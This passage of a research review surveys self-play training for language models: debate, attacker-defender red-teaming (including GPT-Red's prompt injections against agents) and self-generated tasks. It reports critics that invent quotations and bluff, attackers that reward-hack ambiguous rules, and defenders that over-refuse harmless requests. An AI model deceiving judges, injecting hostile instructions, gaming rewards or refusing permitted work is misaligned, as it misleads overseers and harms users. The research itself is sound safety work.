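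Instructing the critic to be honest did not help. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. It invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, although the solver also argued poorly, relying on capital letters and accusations.

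Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that had a less favourable result. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems, again with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to raise false objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the version with a rebuttal, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then argued against it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

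Accuracy improved even as the judge got worse. This is possible because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so the judge only has to favor correct solutions over wrong ones. A judge who accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones makes many mistakes but still rewards the model for being right.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two experiments comes from how hard the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and criticise solutions well, so it had less to gain from learning mathematics. Its designers also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an artificial handicap.

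### Winning, informing the judge and withstanding a new opponent

A debater can win more often without helping the judge reach the truth, and a debater that does both is not necessarily hard to beat. The experiments provide good evidence that self-play improves win rates. Arnesen and colleagues' final debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate others.

With self-play, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points in the story debates, held steady for much of training in the Gemini experiment, and fell in the Qwen experiment. The model's own answers became more accurate in both mathematics experiments, and that accuracy matters most if people will use the model without a debate.

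None of the three experiments tested the debaters against a new opponent trained to beat them. Kenton and colleagues came closest by pairing solvers with critics from slightly earlier or later in the same training run. Solvers improved against a given critic for about the first 40% of training, and critics improved against a given solver for about the first 25%. After that, neither side clearly improved, and there was no obvious cycling. This shows that the early progress was real, but all the opponents came from the same run and behaved similarly.

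A best-response test would also be harder to interpret than in Go. If a new critic beats a frozen solver, it may have found errors in the solutions or a weakness in the judge. The long-winded critics in the early runs won against correct solutions too, so improving the solver's mathematics would not have protected it. A fair test would therefore need to measure how often the new critic wins when the solver is right.

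Arnesen and colleagues showed their debates to GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

### What does the judge need?

Whether a debate helps depends heavily on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this without any training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of the model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

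The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by always agreeing.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
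| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this and made the judge check less. When gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict without a critic, it had verified the solution itself in 67 to 82% of cases. With a critic, that share fell to 16 to 31%, and the model tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

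This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they describe the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Replies also added little in the story debates, but in the Gemini experiment a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak and the critic had learned to bluff. Rebuttals may matter more when training has given the critic a reason to deceive.

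*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and language-model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

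Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when judges heard from a single consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing would be right half the time, so a single judge was still unreliable after reading a debate.

The results for language models were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite statistically significant), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Increasing a panel of models from three to seven judges did not significantly improve its verdicts. This is a problem for debate training because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can provide, and the models that replace them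 may be the judges that benefit least.

### Human judges and skilled persuaders

Human judges may also be vulnerable to debaters who are much more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and were paid to research them.

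People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI model increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence. Among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

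The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and lost their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

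If the same is true of human judges in a debate, training might reward debaters for making as many claims as possible, much as the Gemini critic learned to write at length. But the people in this study heard only one side, on policy questions that often have no correct answer. In a debate, an opponent could point out the false claims. Under the original rule that a debater caught in a lie loses, making 37 claims would be risky because any false one could lose the debate.

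Word limits may also offer some protection. They prevented the Gemini critic from overwhelming its judge, and Carro and colleagues limited their debaters to 100 words per turn. However, those debaters had not been trained to win, so the study's human judges never faced debaters who had practised on people like them.

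## Can training attackers and defenders together make language models harder to manipulate?

Training attackers and defenders together makes language models harder to manipulate, but mainly by the kinds of attack the training covers. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model helps instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

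Developers usually defend a language model by collecting known attacks and training the model to resist them, which leaves it exposed to new ones. In the experiments below, the attacker is a language model that also learns, so its attacks change as the defence improves.

### The basic game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, trying to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten version and responds. Each role can reason privately before it acts.

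A separate classifier then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. If harm and refusal each count for one point, the defender's rewards are:

| Request | Response | Points for harm | Points for refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
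| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total reward, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker earns a separate reward for preserving each request's original intent, which stops it from turning every request into a harmful one.

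The proof that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely assumes that a refusal earns exactly zero and an unsafe answer earns less. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium payoff is at least zero. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the two policies would not be at equilibrium. The rewards in the table don't quite fit this assumption, because refusing a harmful request earns +2.

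### Does it help if the attacker learns?

The researchers compared Self-RedTeam with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. The first three columns show how often attacks from three public test collections succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary chat answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Chat quality |
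|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Self-play protected the model better than defender-only training, but both made it much worse at ordinary conversation. Adding examples of ordinary answers to the training restored chat quality but lost some of the safety gains. With those examples included, self-play had no advantage over defender-only training on one of the three collections.

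Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

The trained models were much weaker in longer conversations. An attack program that plans over several turns still succeeded in 62 to 80% of cases, compared with 76 to 88% before training. The training game had only one request and one response, which may be why training helped so little.

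Safety Self-Play, the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also uses one model as both attacker and defender, and adds a memory of past failures. A judge model scores each response from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so a score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. The rewards always add to 1, which makes the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

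When either role does badly, the program stores the case for later practice. It gives priority to cases with a high value of

(1 − r) + c√(ln N/(n + 1)),

where r is the model's latest reward on the case, n is the number of times the model has already practised it, N is the number of stored cases and c is a constant. The first term favours cases that the model handles badly, and the second favours cases it has rarely revisited. With c = 1 and 100 stored cases, a new case with a reward of 0.5 gets a priority of 2.65. A complete failure that the model has already practised nine times gets 1.68. AlphaStar's preference for difficult opponents served a similar purpose.

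Six existing attack methods succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B in 39 to 95% of attempts, and in 1 to 3% after Safety Self-Play. Without the stored cases, they succeeded in 4 to 6%. But the training also lowered the model's scores, from 79.5% to 72.6% on a broad knowledge test and from 84.8% to 78.0% on a programming test. The trained model refused 25.3% of safe requests in a test of excessive caution, although four other defences refused more. All the requests in the training game were harmful, so the game's reward did not discourage the model from refusing harmless ones.

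### Why the rewards need not sum to zero

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy. Their defender should answer harmless requests fully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. Suppose that a judge scores answers to a harmful request from 0 to 1, both for how well they deflect it and for how far they comply with it. The table compares zero-sum rewards with those in AdvGame, the researchers' method:

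| Answer to a harmful request | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With zero-sum rewards, the attacker does as well by provoking gibberish as by getting a harmful answer, so it may never learn realistic attacks. AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker gains only if the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other.

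AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. The evidence on this is mixed, because Wang and colleagues found that their defence worked less well without a shared model.

This game is simpler than poker in one respect, because the defender sees the prompt before it responds. Its best answer to that prompt therefore doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses prompts. The attacker contributes by choosing which prompts the defender practises on.

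Paulus and colleagues measured how much this contribution was worth by changing one component at a time. The figures are attack success rates against Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
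| No averaging of recent model weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but the other two components mattered more. The first is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better, which language models do more reliably than assigning scores. The second is to generate training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights instead of its latest weights, which makes learning more stable.

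The researchers then ran attack programs that adapt to the trained model. Two programs that refine readable prompts by trial and error succeeded in 45% and 49% of cases against the original Qwen model, but in 7% and 10% against the trained one. A third, which needs access to the model's weights and can produce unreadable text, still succeeded against the trained model in 25% of cases. AdvGame was not designed to resist that kind of attack.

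Excessive caution increased more in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen. Llama's compliance with harmless requests that look suspicious fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

The models trained in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters. OpenAI has since used the same general approach on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that began as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models. The paper calls the method self-play, but the attacker faced many separate defender models, so the method is closer to population training as defined here.

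A round of training works as follows:

1. The program selects a task, such as researching a topic online, and a defender to carry it out. It also selects a place for the attack, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response.
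3. The attacker submits its final version. Programs and language models check that it obeys the rules, for example that it changes only material a real attacker could reach. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task. Both models then learn from the result.

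These rewards do not have to sum to zero either. A defender that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious defeats the attack but earns nothing, because it has not done what the user asked. OpenAI adapted most of the tasks from environments it had already built for ordinary training.

### Frozen attackers and single defenders

Wallace and colleagues tested the method in smaller, controlled experiments. An attacker tried to make a defender break its developer's instructions, and a program checked whether the defender had done so. One defender trained against a frozen model prompted to attack, another against a frozen model that could also test its draft attacks, and a third against an attacker that learned. The third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust on separate tests.

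The attacker's later versions were better than its earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the two models were making progress rather than cycling. By contrast, attackers that trained alone against a frozen defender became better at beating that defender but worse at beating others, and they were more likely to repeat the same few strategies.

When the attacker trained against a single defender that was also learning, it often still settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders solved this, especially when they were strong against different attacks. In one experiment, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. The attacks it found against one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

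According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the finished GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 public competition, while human participants succeeded in 13%. Part of its advantage came from testing drafts of its attacks. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test attacks first.

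GPT-Red also manipulated a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

### What did GPT-5.6 gain?

GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6, so the two did not learn together. Instead, attackers and defenders adapt to each other across generations of models. Earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train previous models, and GPT-Red then practised against some of those models.

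Wallace and colleagues report these results for GPT-5.6:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition's scenarios, which were not used in training | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong GPT-Red attacks, task collections and a whole domain withheld from training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them |
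| One hard category of direct attacks | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, instead of hiding instructions in something the agent reads.

The first two results differ so much because OpenAI deliberately chose harder attacks for the second test. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. The first test counts every attempt GPT-Red made, including poor ones. The withheld domain was coding by agents.

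A model can also become safer by losing ordinary abilities or refusing more legitimate requests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for both and found that neither had happened.

### Testing the evidence

GPT-Red generated both the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and most of those used to test it. Testing on withheld attacks shows that GPT-5.6 did not just memorise the training attacks, but any weakness that GPT-Red cannot find will be missing from both sets. KataGo had a similar problem when it learned to beat one adversary and then lost to a retrained version of that adversary.

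The equivalent test here would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it, but OpenAI has not reported such a test. Its smaller experiments suggest that the new attacker would do better than GPT-Red, because attackers trained against one frozen defender specialized in beating it.

The human attacks do not fill this gap, because people wrote them in 2025 for older models and could not study GPT-5.6. Adaptive attackers, who change their methods after studying a defence, have defeated many published defences.

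The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% also partly reflects how OpenAI chose the category. An early version of GPT-Red discovered these attacks, and they became notable because they worked so well on models such as GPT-5.1. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the smaller experiments are better evidence that a learning attacker causes the improvement.

The programs and models that checked the attacks could also make mistakes. If they rejected a realistic attack, GPT-Red would learn to avoid it and the defenders would never practise against it. If they accepted an unrealistic one, GPT-Red could earn rewards without exposing a real weakness. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and judged the checks to be highly effective. However, they also report reward hacking in the direct-attack tasks, where attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules that could lead a program to mark a reasonable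 reply as a violation.

Later tests support the method but suggest that OpenAI's own measurements overstate the progress. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports updated figures for Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts, and its attacks hidden in other material succeeded in 3.77%.

OpenAI continued this kind of training for its next major model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Both tests in the table concern hidden instructions:

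| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test: share of attempts that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's test: chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The failure rate fell 18-fold in OpenAI's test and about threefold in Gray Swan's. The different measures explain little of this gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. The gap is probably because Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than other attackers' styles. Even Gray Swan's test may be too easy, since its 1,810 attacks came from competitions held months before Astra's release.

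Robustness to prompt injection did not automatically extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August versions of the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so this result would be expected if models mainly learn to resist the attacks they train on.

Astra did get better at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI tested it against attackers that adapt over several turns. These attackers were not used in its training and differed considerably from the ones that were. This is better evidence of general robustness than a test against GPT-Red, although OpenAI built these attackers too.

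Even a low failure rate can be a problem for an agent that reads thousands of emails and web pages, because an attacker can try many times. Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model, and these can matter as much as its training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without such safeguards and 0.5% with them.

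## How much of the verifier and the simulator can self-play do without?

Self-play can do without human-written problems, and a model can write new games to play. The outside check on answers is harder to remove. Models can improve by rewarding themselves or one another for agreeing, but this can also reinforce mistakes. No method has yet used self-play alone to create realistic simulated people to negotiate with or persuade.

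### Problems that a model sets for itself

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems that people have collected, with known answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the self-play method mentioned earlier, a model instead writes its own programming tasks, and the programming language Python checks them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that Python returns. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

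- the output, given the program and the input
- an input that leads to the output, given the program and the output
- the program, given some inputs and outputs and a short description.

Before a task enters training, Python runs the program twice. The system discards the task if the program fails, uses forbidden packages or gives two different outputs. If the solver's success rate on a task is s, the proposer's reward is

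1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The formula rewards the proposer most for tasks the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, while four successes earn 0.5.

Training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score in programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. A three-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving.

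The check works only for programs that always give the same output for the same input. A supplier who refuses an offer on Monday may accept it on Friday, so a realistic simulation of that supplier would fail the check.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) judges answers by how often the solver repeats them instead of checking them with Python. Two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver, take turns training. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the attempts give that answer, and it is penalized for repeating itself. The solver then trains on questions with intermediate agreement. If six of ten attempts give the answer 12 when the right answer is 15, training makes the solver more likely to answer 12.

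*R-Zero* reports that its method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average by 6.49 points. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran it for longer and saw a smaller gain, from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round. Performance then fell, and after ten rounds the model was 11.6 points below its starting score.

To find out why, the study used GPT-5.6-Sol to examine 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions, with no missing conditions or contradictions, fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Among questions that passed R-Zero's agreement filter, only 27.6% were valid by round five. This is probably because flawed questions make the solver answer inconsistently, and the filter cannot distinguish them from usefully difficult ones. The questions also became repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from round five, and R-Zero's repetition penalty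 missed many of the repeats because it compares wording.

Li and colleagues then trained two models on 1,273 questions each. The sets shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were flawed in one set and repaired in the other. The model trained on the repaired set finished 3.4 points higher, so flawed questions caused part of the decline.

The paper's own version, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. It also compares each new question with eight others and gives no reward if any has the same underlying structure. R-Quest was still improving in round ten, when it was 5.75 points above the base model. It needed GPT-5.6-Sol only before self-play began, but it kept mixing some of the labelled examples into later training.

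Other evidence on stalling is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that a related method raised a mathematics model's score from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further training added little or did harm. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that also process images, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's questioner a few human-written examples and adds human problems to the training data.

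Human examples also make the queries more varied. When Yu and colleagues asked models for 1,000 queries without giving them examples, the most varied set scored 12.0 on a measure of the effective number of distinct kinds of query. Prompts that drew on a pool of 175 human-written tasks raised the score to 29.1.

### Documents and reward models as graders

In *SPICE* (2025), the questioner takes a document from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the document. The solver answers without seeing the document. The questioner therefore has information that the solver lacks, and the answer is tied to a source outside the model. *SPICE* reports strong gains in mathematics and general reasoning, and better results than self-play without documents. The documents are still human work, however, and errors in them become errors in the reward. They can also support a question about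 how suppliers responded to past offers, but they cannot provide a supplier's response to a new offer.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score responses. A single language model plays both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which follows them. The challenger gains when the solver's average score falls. If the solver's answers average 3 on one instruction and 1 on another, the second is below the overall average of 2, so training makes the challenger more likely to write instructions like it.

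GPT-4o compared answers from a trained version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the original model's. The trained model won 40.1% of comparisons, almost as many as the 40.9% won by a model trained on human-written instructions. Against itself, the original model would win about a third of comparisons and tie another third.

Some runs eventually degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whatever they were about. To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to both players' rewards, which the original model assigned using seven criteria they had written. The win rate was then 40.6%, and they report that training could continue effectively without limit. The game was no longer zero-sum, so the stability came from the quality score rather than from competition.

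Another problem is that the challenger can ask for things a reward model cannot test. After 1,000 steps, one instruction asked how to build a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre tank of air. A reward model can judge the answer only on qualities like style and plausibility.

### GameSmith: letting a model write the games

A game program avoids these grading problems, but someone has to write it. SPIRAL used three hand-written games. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write more from three templates, each based on one of SPIRAL's games: placing pieces on a grid, betting with hidden cards, and trading goods with private values.

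The fixed part of each template assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see. A model fills in one to four functions, which determine whether a move is legal, what happens next and who has won. The model cannot accidentally reveal a hidden card or give both players a win, because it does not write the code that controls visibility and rewards.

New games go through these steps:

1. One model, the designer, writes the rules in ordinary language.
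2. Another, the engineer, turns them into code. If a test fails, the engineer sees the result and can try again a limited number of times.
3. Automatic tests check that the game ends, remains zero-sum, conceals hidden information and is playable by a simple program.
4. A model from a different family writes its own code from the same rules, without seeing the first version. Both programs then play from the same random starting points with the same method of choosing moves. If any outcome differs, the system rejects the game.
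5. The system also rejects duplicates of existing games.

The fourth step catches games that run smoothly but don't follow their rules. Suppose the winning hand should be the one whose total leaves the largest remainder when divided by 7, but the engineer's code compares the totals themselves. Hands worth 13 and 15 expose the error. Their remainders are 6 and 1, so 13 should win, but the code picks 15. The check can still fail if both models misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

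The process added 26 games to the original three. The researchers then produced 336 variants. Of these, 163 change a game's rules or size, and 173 change only how the text presents the game.

In training, Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself, then learned from its own self-play. The comparisons between sources of imitation data used equal amounts of text.

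| Training given to Qwen3-4B-Base | Average over 13 reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, new games, moves without the reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation, ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Imitation, GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's baselines | 62.7 |
| The same, then self-play with GameSmith's baselines | 64.9 |

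Imitation therefore accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Most of that did not depend on the new games, which added 1.9 points over SPIRAL's three games. Variety did matter, since increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 while keeping the number of example games fixed raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

Self-play needed a new baseline because each variant appeared too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to work well. GameSmith plays each selected variant five times. For each game, it combines the average result of the other four, ȳ, with a prediction m based on the variant's rules, size and seat:

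b = (4ȳ + 4m)/(4 + 4).

If the other four games averaged +0.5 and the prediction was +0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win gets an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A further adjustment reflects how good the position was before each move.

The results varied between models. Self-play added 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base but only 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. For Mistral-Nemo, imitating ordinary reasoning problems gave 53.7, well above the 48.8 from the full GameSmith method.

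People still supplied the three templates, the zero-sum scoring, the flow of information and the tests. In the trading games, the program gives each player the value of every item, so players don't have to decide what to value. The main results are scores on reasoning tests, which do not show how well the model would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Learning without an outside score

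Some methods take their reward from other models or from the learner itself. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models from different families answer the same human-written mathematics problems 12 times each, and each model earns a reward for matching the other's most common answer. This is cooperative training between different models rather than self-play.

Four models' average scores on seven tests rose by 3.0 to 7.9 points. All four slightly outperformed copies trained with the correct answers. When a model instead learned from its own majority answer, its accuracy eventually collapsed.

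Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. Let p be the chance that a model answers a particular problem correctly, with all wrong answers grouped together. A model that rewards its own majority answer becomes always right if p starts above 1/2 and always wrong if it starts below. Two models that learn at the same rate and reward each other both become right if

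p_A + p_B > 1,

and both become wrong if the sum is below 1.

| Model A's starting chance | Model B's starting chance | Each learns from itself | They learn from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | A becomes right, B wrong | Both become right |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | A becomes right, B wrong | Both become wrong |

A partner model can correct a model's errors or introduce new ones. Pairing works best when the two models make different mistakes, and in the experiments, gains were larger when they agreed less often. If both models share a misconception, the method cannot correct it. The answers must also be easy to compare, as numbers are, whereas two good replies to a supplier's offer rarely match.

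In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model does the work, judges it and redesigns the process. Copies of Qwen3.6-27B form a team for a programming-based research task, such as testing a trading strategy. The model compares each result with its best so far, then revises what each copy does and what the copies report to one another. Afterward, it repeats the task 18 times with the best arrangement, ranks the results and trains on the top 15.

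After two cycles, the model won 69.9% of comparisons with the original on three new tasks, as judged by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose verdicts were not used in training. Its own judgments agreed with theirs 93% of the time, up from 73%. These results are encouraging, but two cycles may be too few to show a decline, since R-Zero started to decline only after its third round. The model also had outside help, because GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks and the computer showed whether the team's code ran.

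*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes even the human text that language models normally start from. It trains two networks, each with random initial weights and fewer than 25 million parameters. A generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time.

The generator receives a reward for programs whose output would change the learner's weights in a direction similar to its recent progress. An earlier idea was to reward output that was hard to predict, but random bytes meet that criterion and teach the learner nothing. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000.

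With more training, the learner became better at predicting real text, images and audio, although it had never trained on any of them. Cowsik and colleagues attribute this to patterns, such as copying and recursion, that occur in many kinds of data. Particular facts, they write, "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world". They did use some real text and DNA sequences to choose training settings.

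None of these three methods was tested against an adversary. They do not train a policy to face an opponent, so even large gains are weak evidence of resistance to manipulation.

### What people still supply

The table shows where each part of the training comes from. "World" means whatever responds to the agent's actions, apart from the scoring.

| Method | Tasks | Rules | Scoring | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
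| Text games (SPIRAL) | Researchers | Game program | Game program | Game program and a copy of the model |
| Negotiation (Advantage Alignment) | Researchers | Game program | Stated values of the items | A copy of the model |
| Debate | Researchers | Turn order and length limits | Judge model | An opposing copy |
| Attack and defence (GPT-Red) | Mostly existing training tasks | Limits on what attackers can change | Programs and judge models | Simulated tools, emails and websites, plus other models |
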